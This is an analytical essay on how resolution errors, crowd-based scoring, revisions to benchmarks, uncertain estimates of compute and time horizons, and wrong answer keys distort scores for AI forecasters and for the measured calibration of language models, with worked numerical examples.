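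Scoring only questions that have already resolved can make a calibrated forecaster look badly miscalibrated. Suppose each of 1,000 events has a 20% chance of happening by 2036, and 20 of them happen in the first year. After that year, only those 20 questions have resolved, all as yes, so a calibrated forecaster who said 20% would appear wrong by 80 percentage points. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a widely cited test set by Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% of those in another were trivial to answer for anyone who knew that they had resolved. It recommends using only questions for which either answer would be known by the scoring date, though such a test provides little evidence about long-range forecasts.

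### Using the crowd's forecast as the outcome

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench takes some of its questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and many of these stay open for months or years. While a question is open, ForecastBench scores models using the crowd's current forecast as the outcome. If a model's forecast was 30% and the crowd's is now 40%, the model's score is (0.3 − 0.4)² = 0.01. Once the question resolves, the real answer replaces the crowd's forecast.

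This is a form of scoring against a probability. It gives results within weeks, and a model doesn't lose points because an unlikely event happened. If the crowd's forecast equals the true chance of the event, the method also ranks forecasters correctly on average.

Scoring open questions against the market's forecasts rewards agreement with the market even when the market is wrong. Suppose a market gives a 5% chance to each of many unlikely events that really happen 2% of the time. A calibrated forecaster who says 2% gets a squared error of 0.0009 per question, and a forecaster who copies the market gets 0. Once the questions resolve, the calibrated forecaster does better, with an expected squared error of 0.0196 compared with 0.0205 for the copier. A reliability diagram drawn from the open questions would show the copier as perfectly calibrated, because it compares the market with itself.

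The method also doesn't reveal a forecaster's good judgement until the crowd's estimate moves closer to theirs. Suppose the market puts the chance of an event at 40%, a better-informed forecaster puts it at 90%, and the event eventually happens. The forecaster's better judgement won't show in the score until the market moves towards 90%.

| Brier score when the market stands at | Better-informed forecaster (90%) | Copier (40%) |
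|---|---|---|
| 40% (no change) | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 70% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 100% (resolved yes) | 0.01 | 0.36 |

The better-informed forecaster takes the lead once the market passes 65%, so the method rewards people who anticipate where the crowd is heading. It gives no credit for being right about something the crowd continues to get wrong.

Open questions also produce lower scores. A calibrated forecaster who copies a market price of 40% scores 0 against an unchanged market but can expect 0.24 against real outcomes. An average over open and resolved questions therefore depends on how many are still open, which affects comparisons across time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, compares current AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. The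 superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions that have had much longer to resolve. The institute adjusts scores for question difficulty, but some superforecasters objected that each adjustment adds uncertainty to the comparison, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its complaint about copying is well founded. Its *Not So Fast* cites the institute's finding that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 correlated at 0.994 with market prices. Copying a good market is a sensible way to forecast, but a score against the same market can't show whether the model would do well on a question that has no market, where a decision-maker would most need it.

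### Training on human forecasts

The crowd's forecasts can also help recalibrate a model. Each question resolves only once, and a single yes can't show whether the event had a 55% or 95% chance. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, therefore trained a calibrator on both the outcomes and the human forecasts. It is a small language model that reads a question and another model's forecast, then outputs a mixture of five Beta distributions (flexible curves between 0 and 1) over the event's probability. The mixture's mean is the adjusted forecast, and its variance expresses how uncertain that forecast is.

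Training minimizes the sum of two penalties: the log score of the mean against the recorded outcome, and the distance between the distribution and a histogram of the human forecasts. The outcomes alone can't determine the variance, because a narrow distribution and a wide one with the same mean get the same log score.

Dai and colleagues collected 11,355 resolved questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, trained the calibrator on those that resolved before April 2025 and tested it on 1,614 that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. These are the results for forecasts by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4:

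| Forecasts | Brier score | ECE, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, unadjusted | 0.146 | 10.4 |
| One adjustment formula for all questions (Platt scaling) | 0.129 | 3.4 |
| Calibrator, trained on outcomes only | 0.128 | 3.6 |
| Calibrator, trained on outcomes and human forecasts | 0.125 | 2.7 |
| Human crowd | 0.061 | 5.5 |

Most of the improvement in calibration came from the adjustment itself. Adding the human forecasts lowered the ECE for Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B but raised it slightly for two Qwen models. It more consistently improved the models' ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. The crowd's Brier score is half the calibrator's even though its ECE is twice as high, which again shows that ECE measures little of what a forecaster knows. The comparison somewhat favors the crowd, since the Polymarket figures include prices from shortly before each market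 closed.

To test how much the calibrator depends on good human forecasts, Dai and colleagues corrupted the forecasts during training but left the outcomes unchanged. The baseline differs slightly from the one in the table above because this test used fewer training settings.

| Change to the human forecasts | Brier score | ECE, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.126 | 3.6 |
| Left out entirely | 0.127 | 3.0 |
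| A quarter replaced with random numbers | 0.131 | 8.4 |
| Half replaced with random numbers | 0.144 | 13.8 |
| Moved halfway toward 50% | 0.157 | 17.4 |
| Moved 1.5 times as far from 50% | 0.125 | 3.2 |
| Raised by 10 points | 0.137 | 10.9 |
| Lowered by 10 points | 0.125 | 3.0 |

Random and underconfident forecasts did the most harm because they trained the calibrator to stay near 50%. Overconfident forecasts and forecasts that were too low did no harm. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the test questions, 83% of which resolved as no, so errors that pushed forecasts toward zero tended to help. The same errors would probably hurt on a set of questions where more resolved as yes.

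The experiment doesn't test what happens when the recorded outcomes are wrong. In principle, human forecasts offer some protection, because if the crowd gave an event 3% and it is wrongly recorded as having happened, the second penalty pulls the calibrator back toward 3%. But for Polymarket questions, Dai and colleagues built the histogram from the market's price over time, and the price follows the expected settlement as well as the event. In the minerals market, the price rose from about 9% to nearly 100% as the vote went through. A wrong settlement can therefore corrupt both the outcome and the histogram used in training.

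### One wrong answer in a close contest

Metaculus compares bots with professional forecasters in a series of tournaments called FutureEval. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 20.03 points per question. The lead shrank to 1.25 points in spring 2026, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a lead of 0.26 points that summer.

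For a yes/no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. If the answer is yes, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

If the answer is no, the formula uses the two probabilities of a no. A positive score means that the bots did better. Changing the recorded answer from no to yes therefore changes the score by

100 × [ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(q/(1 − q))]

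where p is the bots' forecast and q the professionals'. This is the difference in log odds, which grows quickly near 0% and 100%.

Suppose a question was recorded as yes when the true answer was no, and the bots had given yes a 1% chance and the professionals 3%. The bots would score 100 × ln(1/3) = −109.9 on that question instead of 100 × ln(0.99/0.97) = +2.0, so the error lowers their score by 111.9 points. The spring comparison used 99 questions. If the summer one used the same number, this error lowers the bots' average by 1.13 points, more than four times the professionals' lead, and correcting it would put the bots ahead by 0.87 points. If the professionals had said 1% and the bots 3%, correcting it would increase the professionals' lead to 1.39 points.

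| Bots | Professionals | Bots' score if yes | Bots' score if no | Effect of one wrong answer on the average of 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | −230.3 | +0.9 | 2.34 |
| 1% | 3% | −109.9 | +2.0 | 1.13 |
| 10% | 15% | −40.5 | +5.7 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 60% | −18.2 | +22.3 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 52% | −3.9 | +4.1 | 0.08 |

Even a wrong answer to a question on which the teams forecast 50% and 60% would move the average by more than 0.26. With the 1% and 3% forecasts, the contest would need about 430 questions for one wrong answer to move the average by only as much as the professionals' lead.

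This doesn't overturn Wilson's conclusion that the teams' scores don't differ significantly. The reported p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so chance could easily move the average further than one wrong answer would. One wrong answer could change which team is reported as ahead when the scores are this close, but it couldn't have produced the 20-point lead of 2025.

A steady rate of wrong answers is a bigger problem than a single one because it favours one side. Suppose an event has a 1% chance, and one team forecasts 1% and the other 3%. Scored against the true outcomes, the accurate team leads by an average of 0.92 points per question. If the record flips 2% of answers, it shows yes 2.96% of the time, and the accurate team trails by 1.27 points per question. This is the log score's reward for clamping, and here a flip rate of only about 0.8% is enough to reverse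 the result. Bosse and colleagues' audit, which found one false yes among some 70 noes, can't rule out a rate that high.

### What organisers could correct

Ferro's corrected score applies directly to this contest. If 2% of outcomes are flipped, the accurate team would gain 4.4 points instead of 2.0 for a recorded no on the question with forecasts of 1% and 3%, and lose 112.2 instead of 109.9 for a recorded yes. Its average score would return to 0.92. But the flip rate is hard to measure. To estimate a rate of 2% with a standard error of half a percentage point, an organiser would have to audit about 780 questions, which would take 170 hours at 13 minutes each. The rates for yes and no would each need their own sample.

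The organiser of a 99-question contest could save work by rechecking only the answers that matter most, which are those to the ten questions where the teams' log odds differ most. Resolving these again by hand would take a little over two hours. The organiser should choose the questions from the forecasts alone, because rechecking only the surprising answers would make the audit one-sided, as it was in the trivia test.

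When resolvers disagree about a question's wording, a scorer could use the share who said yes as the outcome. The sample could then also include questions that organisers now annul, though forecasters would need to know the rule in advance.

None of these benchmarks appears to correct its published scores for questions that were resolved incorrectly. Metaculus annuls unclear questions and, in the bot tournament, gives less weight to questions whose answers are likely to be related. ForecastBench adjusts for question difficulty. Bosse and colleagues measured their resolver's error rate, which few others have done, but they report ordinary Brier scores.

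## Forecasts about AI progress

Questions about AI progress often resolve by comparing a number with a threshold. The number might be a model's score on a test, the amount of computing used to train it, or the length of the tasks it can finish, and someone has to measure or estimate it. A resolver can copy the figure correctly and still mark a good forecast wrong, because the figure may depend on how the testers ran the test, may be an outsider's estimate, or may be revised later.

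### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, connects AI models to the games through two different pieces of software. With the Standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores from September 2026:

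| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with the adapter in November, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*. It scored 70.3% on the Standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

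Suppose a forecaster gave an 80% chance that OpenAI's best model would score above 85% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of November. Their Brier score would be 0.04 if the question resolved on the adapter score and 0.64 if it resolved on the Standard score. A sceptic who gave a 20% chance would get 0.64 and 0.04 respectively.

Neither figure is a mistake, so the error rates a and b don't apply. The Standard setup treats every company's model alike, so it suits comparisons between companies. The adapter is a better guide to what the model can do with support from its developer's software. A question about "the best score on ARC-AGI-3" has another possible answer, 72.56%, which was the winning score in ARC Prize's competition for open-source programs that work offline.

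If the question doesn't specify a setup, an honest forecaster has to predict both which setup the resolver will use and how well the model will do. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that the resolver will use the adapter, and that the model has a 95% chance of scoring above 85% with it and a 5% chance without it. They should forecast 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 5% = 59%. Another forecaster with the same beliefs about the model might expect the resolver to use the Standard setup, and would give a much lower probability. Their scores would differ only because they read the question differently.

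The problem is worse in a tournament with twenty questions about the same benchmark. The choice of setup can move all twenty answers at once, so the forecasters' scores depend on closer to one independent event than twenty. A calibration test that treats the questions as independent will greatly understate the uncertainty in its result.

### When the test itself changes

Organisers sometimes change a benchmark's problems. FrontierMath is a collection of hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Its hardest tier, Tier 4, had 50 problems when it came out in July 2025, and Epoch kept 48 of them private for testing. OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), reports a score of 98% on "FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)". QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) gives 97.6%.

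Judging by the more precise figure of 97.6%, the revised tier probably has six or seven fewer scored problems than the original. If each problem counts once, 41 correct out of 42 and 40 out of 41 both round to 97.6%, but no whole number correct out of 48 or 50 does. This inference relies on rounding and would fail if Epoch averaged several runs.

Cutting a benchmark tier from 48 problems to 42 can reverse the resolution of a forecasting question. Suppose a model solves 23 problems, all of which remain after the revision. It scores 23/48 = 47.9% on the original tier and 23/42 = 54.8% on the revised one, so a question about whether it passes 50% resolves no on the original tier and yes on the revised one.

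If organisers remove problems because their listed answers were wrong, the highest achievable score on the old version was also below 100%. A wrong answer almost never matches a wrong key on problems like these, so errors in the key can only lower a good model's score. With six wrong keys out of 48, a perfect mathematician would score 87.5%, and a question about passing 90% could never resolve as yes. A weak model that solves two or three problems would hardly be affected, so the faulty key harms forecasts about when AI will master the test much more than forecasts about early models.

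Revisions to a benchmark's problems also distort forecasts of the trend unless the organisers regrade the older models. Anyone who compares an old model's score on the original problems with a new model's score on the revised ones will count part of the revision's effect as progress.

### Training compute that outsiders can only estimate

A model's training compute is the number of arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOP), used to train it. Regulators use training compute to set thresholds, such as the 10²⁵ FLOP that the EU's AI Act uses to identify models that may pose systemic risks. Forecasters therefore get questions about which models will pass 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, but developers rarely publish their models' training compute.

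Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains how outsiders estimate a model's training compute when the developer hasn't disclosed it. If the developer has disclosed the model's size and the amount of training data, outsiders can count the operations. If they know how many chips were used and for how long, they multiply the two by the chips' top speed and by the share of that speed that large training runs usually reach, 30–50%. Otherwise, they fit a curve to models with known compute and test scores, then use it to estimate a new model's compute from its scores.

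Epoch AI checked the last method by hiding the compute of several models and estimating it from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate was 4.6 times too high for DeepSeek-V2 and about a third too low for Llama 3 405B.

These errors are partly systematic. As training methods improve, newer models reach the same test scores with less computing, so a curve fitted to older models overestimates how much computing was used to train them. Epoch gave this as a reason for not estimating the training compute of Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro from its test scores. These overestimates should grow over time.

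In December 2026 Anthropic reported that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that public estimates had typically been too high (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Vladimir Nesov, who publishes such estimates, had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ for the Claude Opus 4 series, but now thinks that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably fell below 10²⁶ (comment on backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*).

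Suppose a resolver had used Nesov's original figure to settle a question about whether one of those models had passed 10²⁶. A forecaster who gave this a 20% chance would have a Brier score of 0.64. If Nesov's new view is right, the score should have been 0.04.

Anthropic had corrected outsiders before. In March 2025, Willison (2025) quoted a note by the writer Ethan Mollick, whom the company had contacted to say that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model. But Anthropic's newer statement covers "most" of its 2026 models without naming them, so it leaves open many questions, including any about Claude Opus 4, which came out in 2025.

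Epoch lists Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶, so a resolver who used that figure would record that the model had passed 10²⁶. But Epoch labels the estimate speculative, its term for a 90% interval that extends a factor of 31 in either direction. It also writes that the true figure is probably between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶. The chance that the model passed 10²⁶ depends on which range the scorer uses and whether the estimate is biased. The table treats both ranges as 90% intervals and assumes a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

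| Description of the uncertainty | Chance above 10²⁶ if the estimate is unbiased | Chance if the estimate is twice too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 × 10²⁶, give or take 31 times | 58% | 45% |
| Between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ | 50% | 5% |

Recording a definite yes is hard to defend on any of these figures. If the scorer assigns yes a 50% probability, forecasters who said 30% and 70% each get an expected Brier score of 0.29. If the scorer records a definite yes, the forecaster who said 30% gets 0.49 and the one who said 70% gets 0.09.

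### Counting the models above a threshold

Errors in individual estimates matter even more when the forecast is a count. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median of 81 models above that level by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval from 45 to 148.

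The record could mislead someone grading the first forecast. Suppose, for example, that there are 60 large models by the start of 2027, and that their true compute has a median of 5 × 10²⁵ and a standard deviation of a factor of 2.5.

| Record | Models counted above 10²⁶ |
|---|---|
| True compute | about 14 |
| Estimates with random errors of similar size | about 18 |
| Estimates with the same random errors, also twice too high | 30 |

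Random errors alone raise the count because more models lie just below the threshold than just above it, so the errors push more models over the threshold than under it. Adding the bias makes the projection of 30 look exactly right, although the true count is much closer to the conservative scenario.

Missing estimates have the opposite effect, making the count too low. Ritchie (2026) reports in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that half the models in a chart of training compute have no estimate, and that the gaps are mostly at the frontier, where models are most likely to exceed 10²⁶. A count based on published estimates may be too high or too low, and it could be right only because two large errors cancel.

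Estimates of training compute differ even for the biggest runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* mentions estimates for one xAI run that range from about 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations. People who agree about the hardware may still disagree about how to count operations. Part of Nesov's revision came from assuming that Anthropic used a more precise number format, in which the same chips perform fewer operations per second. Epoch does not adjust for number formats.

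Naming a source and date in advance, such as Epoch's database on 1 January 2027, would avoid much of this, but forecasters would then be predicting Epoch's estimates as well as the models.

### METR's time horizons

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes estimates of each model's time horizon. It gives a model many software tasks, measures how long each task takes a human expert, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against that time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. In February 2026, METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, its longest estimate up to then, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours. The interval was wide partly because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

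Suppose a question had asked whether any model's time horizon would exceed 16 hours (two working days) by the end of that month. The point estimate is an hour and a half below that threshold, so the question would resolve as no. Scoring a forecast with the interval instead takes three steps.

1. Put the figures on a logarithmic scale, where the interval stretches about twice as far above 14.5 hours as below it.
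2. Treat the upper and lower halves as parts of two bell curves of different widths that meet at 14.5 hours. The standard deviation of the upper one is about 0.98 in natural logarithms.
3. Find the chance of exceeding 16 hours. The logarithm of 16/14.5 is about 0.10, or a tenth of a standard deviation, so the chance is about 46%.

The scorer can then average over the two possible outcomes, as described earlier, with a 46% chance of a yes.

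| What the scorer uses | Forecaster who said 40% | Forecaster who said 10% |
|---|---|---|
| The point estimate (no) | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| METR's interval (46%) | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| METR's interval and an earlier expectation of 9 hours (13%) | 0.19 | 0.11 |

Using the interval reverses the ranking, and the bottom row restores the original order. This kind of interval describes how much the measurement would vary with a different sample of tasks, and the 46% assumes no prior knowledge. But two months earlier, METR had estimated about 6.5 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Someone who had extrapolated from this to about 9 hours, with a standard deviation of a factor of 1.5, would put the chance of exceeding 16 hours at about 13%. When a measurement is this noisy, the ranking depends partly on the scorer's prior, as it did with the optimist and the pessimist.

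For a threshold of 8 hours, the interval matters much less. The chance that the true horizon was longer is about 91% without a prior, and the point estimate is also above 8 hours. A scorer could therefore resolve the questions where the interval makes the answer clear, and annul or give less weight to the rest. The organisers would have to fix this rule in advance.

METR also revises its methods. In January 2026 it enlarged its set of tasks and re-estimated earlier models, which raised the estimated time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 from about 2.3 hours to about 3.5. A question about whether any model released by August 2025 would pass three hours resolves as no on the estimates published that month and yes on the revised ones. As with economic growth, the question should specify which release of the estimates will be used.

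Close calls also occur on measures with much narrower intervals. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.93, with bounds of 146.57 and 152.57. A question asking whether it would reach 150 would resolve as no by 0.07 points, but the data are almost equally consistent with a yes.

### Near misses and disputed judgements

Some forecasts about AI include no numbers. Suppose someone predicts that by the end of the year AI agents will be useful but unreliable assistants in many offices. Judges then have to decide how useful and how unreliable the agents must be, and how many offices count as "many".

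The psychologist Philip Tetlock faced the same difficulty in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), a study of political and economic forecasts by 284 experts over about two decades. When events contradicted their forecasts, the experts often argued that they had nearly been right, that only their timing was wrong, or that something nobody could have foreseen had intervened. Others disputed the official version of what had happened. Tetlock recalculated the scores to take these defences into account.

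- For disputed outcomes, he rescored the forecasts under alternative readings of what had happened.
- For near misses and similar defences, he reduced the distance between the forecast and the outcome, by an amount that depended on how much credit the defence deserved.

Suppose an expert gave a party a 90% chance of winning an election that it lost by a few hundred votes. The ordinary Brier score is 0.9² = 0.81. If the scorer accepts that the party almost won and halves the distance between the forecast and the outcome, the score becomes 0.45² ≈ 0.20.

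There is a good argument for recording a narrow defeat as a partial yes. A narrow defeat and a heavy one both count as no, but the narrow one is much weaker evidence that a forecast of victory was bad. This adjustment resembles scoring against a probability, which weather forecasters do when a thermometer reads close to the threshold.

One objection to adjusting scores for close calls is that it excuses forecasters' mistakes, because only people who were wrong ask for it. Nobody who forecast a party's victory with 90% confidence complains that it won by only a few hundred votes. Suppose 1,000 events each have an 80% chance of happening, and 800 of them happen. If the scorer counts 100 of the 200 that didn't happen as half a yes because they were close, the average outcome is 85%. A forecaster who exaggerates and says 85% then looks perfectly calibrated, and an honest one who says 80% looks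 underconfident. If 100 of the events that happened were equally close and the scorer also counts those as half a yes, the average returns to 80%.

Near-miss credit is defensible if judges apply it to hits as well as misses, and decide which events were close without knowing who forecast what. Granting it on request favours whoever argues best. Tetlock's most confident experts, who interpreted events through one big idea, defended themselves more often than the cautious ones. Adjusting the scores narrowed the gap between the two groups but didn't close it, which makes his main finding more convincing than the unadjusted scores alone would.

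### Grading "AI 2027"

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation, published "AI 2027", a scenario that describes month by month how AI might develop into superhuman systems by the end of 2027. It states some predictions in numbers and many in words. In February 2026 the project graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The project found that the numerical measures had advanced at roughly 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the predictions in words were on schedule.

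A pace is a systematic version of the timing defence. If a milestone due after four months arrives after six, a yes/no question with a four-month deadline resolves as no, but the pace is 67%. The pace keeps information that the yes/no answer loses, and it is calculated the same way for predictions that came true early. But it doesn't fully capture accuracy, because a forecaster can get the average pace right while being wrong about every individual measure.

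*Checking in on AI-2027*, a post on the forum LessWrong from autumn 2025, gave a more favorable outside assessment. It concluded that the predictions for August had come true in September, weeks late rather than months. But one of the scenario's clearest predictions was a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair real software bugs. The best model that August scored 74.5%. In late September Claude Sonnet 4.5 also fell short, scoring 77.2%, or 82.0% when it could make several attempts and submit the best.

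The verdict that the scenario is a few weeks behind and the verdict that progress is at 65% of the predicted pace imply similar dates for early milestones. At 65% of the predicted pace, something due four months after publication arrives about nine weeks late. The verdicts differ much more about later dates. If the scenario is simply a few weeks behind, a milestone due in April 2027 arrives that spring, but if progress continues at 65% of the predicted pace, it arrives about 13 months late. A few months of results can't distinguish the two, and the pace may also change.

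The project gave its lowest grades to numerical forecasts, where graders have little freedom, and its highest to descriptions, where they have a lot. The descriptions may have been better forecasts, but the people who wrote them know what they meant and can count events as matches that a stranger would not. The project published a pace well below 100%, which is some evidence that it was trying to be fair, but little evidence of how other judges would have graded the descriptions.

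Neither assessment can show whether the scenario's authors are calibrated, because a scenario doesn't give probabilities for its details. Suppose 60% of its predictions come true. That would suggest good calibration if the authors had given each one a 60% chance, but overconfidence if they had given each one a 95% chance.

Future AI scenarios could include a probability for each prediction when they are published. Outside judges could then grade the written predictions, mixed with others from people who expect slower progress, without knowing who wrote each one. With three or more judges, the organisers could estimate each judge's error rates from their disagreements and correct the scores, as long as the judges don't share a bias for or against rapid AI progress.

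## Models that rate their own answers

A language model can also forecast whether its own answer is right. For example, it might give the length of a river and say it is 95% sure. The truth X is 1 if the answer is right, and the record Y is the judgment of an answer key or a grader. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) argue in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that researchers should report a calibration score next to every main result. They point out that the calculation needs only a confidence score and a correctness judgment for each example, which most benchmarks already provide. But any mistakes in those judgments carry over into the calibration score.

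### A wrong key mostly fails right answers

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found label errors in fifteen benchmarks. In one question, Jake brings six balloons to a park and buys three more there, and the model must say how many he brought. The answer key gives nine, so a model that correctly answers six is marked wrong, as is a model that answers five or seven. Errors like this reduce the chance b that a right answer is marked right to below 1, but the chance a that a wrong answer is marked right stays near 0.

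The exception is when the answer key and the model make the same mistake. In *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (2026), the key for one task repeated an error from a paper. Twelve models found the correct value and scored about 50% on the task, while two that matched the paper's error scored 100%. Tests with only two options also differ, because when the key is wrong, every wrong answer matches it.

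Suppose a model is right 95% of the time when it gives 95% confidence, errors in the answer key are randomly distributed across questions, and no wrong answer is marked correct.

| Share of keys that are wrong | Answers marked right | Apparent overconfidence | Share of marked mistakes that are really right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 0 points | 0% |
| 1% | 94.1% | 0.9 points | 16% |
| 2% | 93.1% | 1.9 points | 28% |
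| 5% | 90.3% | 4.8 points | 49% |
| 10% | 85.5% | 9.5 points | 66% |
| 25% | 71.3% | 23.8 points | 83% |

When some answer keys are wrong, a calibrated model appears overconfident by the share of wrong keys times its true accuracy, so the effect is largest for the most accurate models. If 10% of keys are wrong, a calibrated model appears overconfident by 9.5 points on answers it gives 95% confidence, but by only 2 points on answers it gives 20%. A worse-calibrated model can therefore appear better calibrated. A model that says 60% and is right 57% of the time is overconfident by 3 points and appears overconfident by 8.7, which is still less than the 9.5 points for the calibrated model that says 95%.

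Wrong answer keys also make a model's improvement harder to see. If its true error rate falls from 5% to 1%, its measured error rate falls only from 14.5% to 10.9%.

Before recalibrating a model, developers can check with little effort whether wrong labels matter. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) suggests independently relabelling a sample, dropping the questions where the labels disagree, and checking whether the calibration error changes. However, this also tends to remove the hard questions.

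Some researchers test whether label errors could explain their results by randomly flipping labels between correct and incorrect. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) flips 10%, 20% and 30% of the labels and finds that its main result still holds. Random flips don't imitate wrong answer keys well, especially at low confidence. If a model is right 10% of the time when it states 10% confidence, flipping 10% of the labels raises its measured accuracy to 18%, while making 10% of the keys wrong lowers it to 9%.

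### What audits of answer keys found

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions in many subjects. The researchers work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Outside experts judged each problem, answer and worked solution, and several AI models attempted each question eight times. In-house experts weighed this evidence and accepted 668 questions unchanged. Two independent teams of experts then proposed repairs for the flawed questions, and the in-house experts chose the final versions. This produced 1,143 revised questions. Nobody could settle whether the other 689 were valid.

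Many revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38.0 points on questions whose problem or answer had changed and by 10.0 points on the whole exam. Those questions therefore made up about 26% of the exam.

Zhai and colleagues also recomputed the calibration errors using the exam's official measure, which is similar to ECE but gives more weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy.

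| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, revised | Calibration error, original | Calibration error, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 56 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 40 | 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 45 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 55 | 46 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 66 | 57 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 56 | 46 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 73 | 63 |

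Each model's calibration error fell by about as much as its accuracy rose, because its stated confidence hardly changed. The flawed questions accounted for between an eighth and a fifth of the original calibration error. The rest appears to come from the models being badly overconfident on this exam. The corrected accuracy might be slightly too high, because AI models proposed some of the repairs and the new answer key may repeat mistakes that models share.

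In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, to 1,000, mostly to remove duplicates, balance the topics and respect publishers' wishes. They then checked the sources for the 1,218 questions left after those cuts and removed 145 (12%) because the question was ambiguous or the sources conflicted. They also corrected some answers and set an acceptable range for numerical ones. During these steps, the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 54.0 to 58.4. Finally, they dropped 73 questions that every leading model solved, which lowered the score to 55.6, close to the 55.1 on the original set.

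Haas and colleagues do not report calibration errors, and their preference for difficult questions would distort any calculated from the new set. Suppose a calibrated model gives 100 answers an 80% chance and 80 are right. If the researchers drop 25 questions that every model solves, the model is right on 55 of the remaining 75, or 73%, and looks overconfident. Choosing questions that models miss also favours those with wrong answer keys, because nearly every model gets them wrong. Haas and colleagues had already favoured missed questions when they removed duplicates, so the 12% may overstate the problem in the original set.

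A mathematics benchmark has had a similar audit. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of its problems. After human review, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* put the share with errors at 42%. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Seven of the removed problems came from Tier 4, which left 41 private problems in that tier, so the 97.6% score mentioned earlier was 40 out of 41.

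The clearest evidence that wrong answer keys hurt strong models most comes from physics. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit six benchmarks, including the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam. In that part, they examined the 98 of 202 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, and removed 86 as flawed. They then retested the models on the remaining 116.

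| Model | Accuracy before audit | Accuracy after audit | Before divided by after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 47.3% | 78.7% | 0.60 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.0% | 75.7% | 0.62 |
| Kimi K3 | 47.0% | 72.8% | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.0% | 64.9% | 0.63 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 31.8% | 51.1% | 0.62 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 24.3% | 38.8% | 0.63 |

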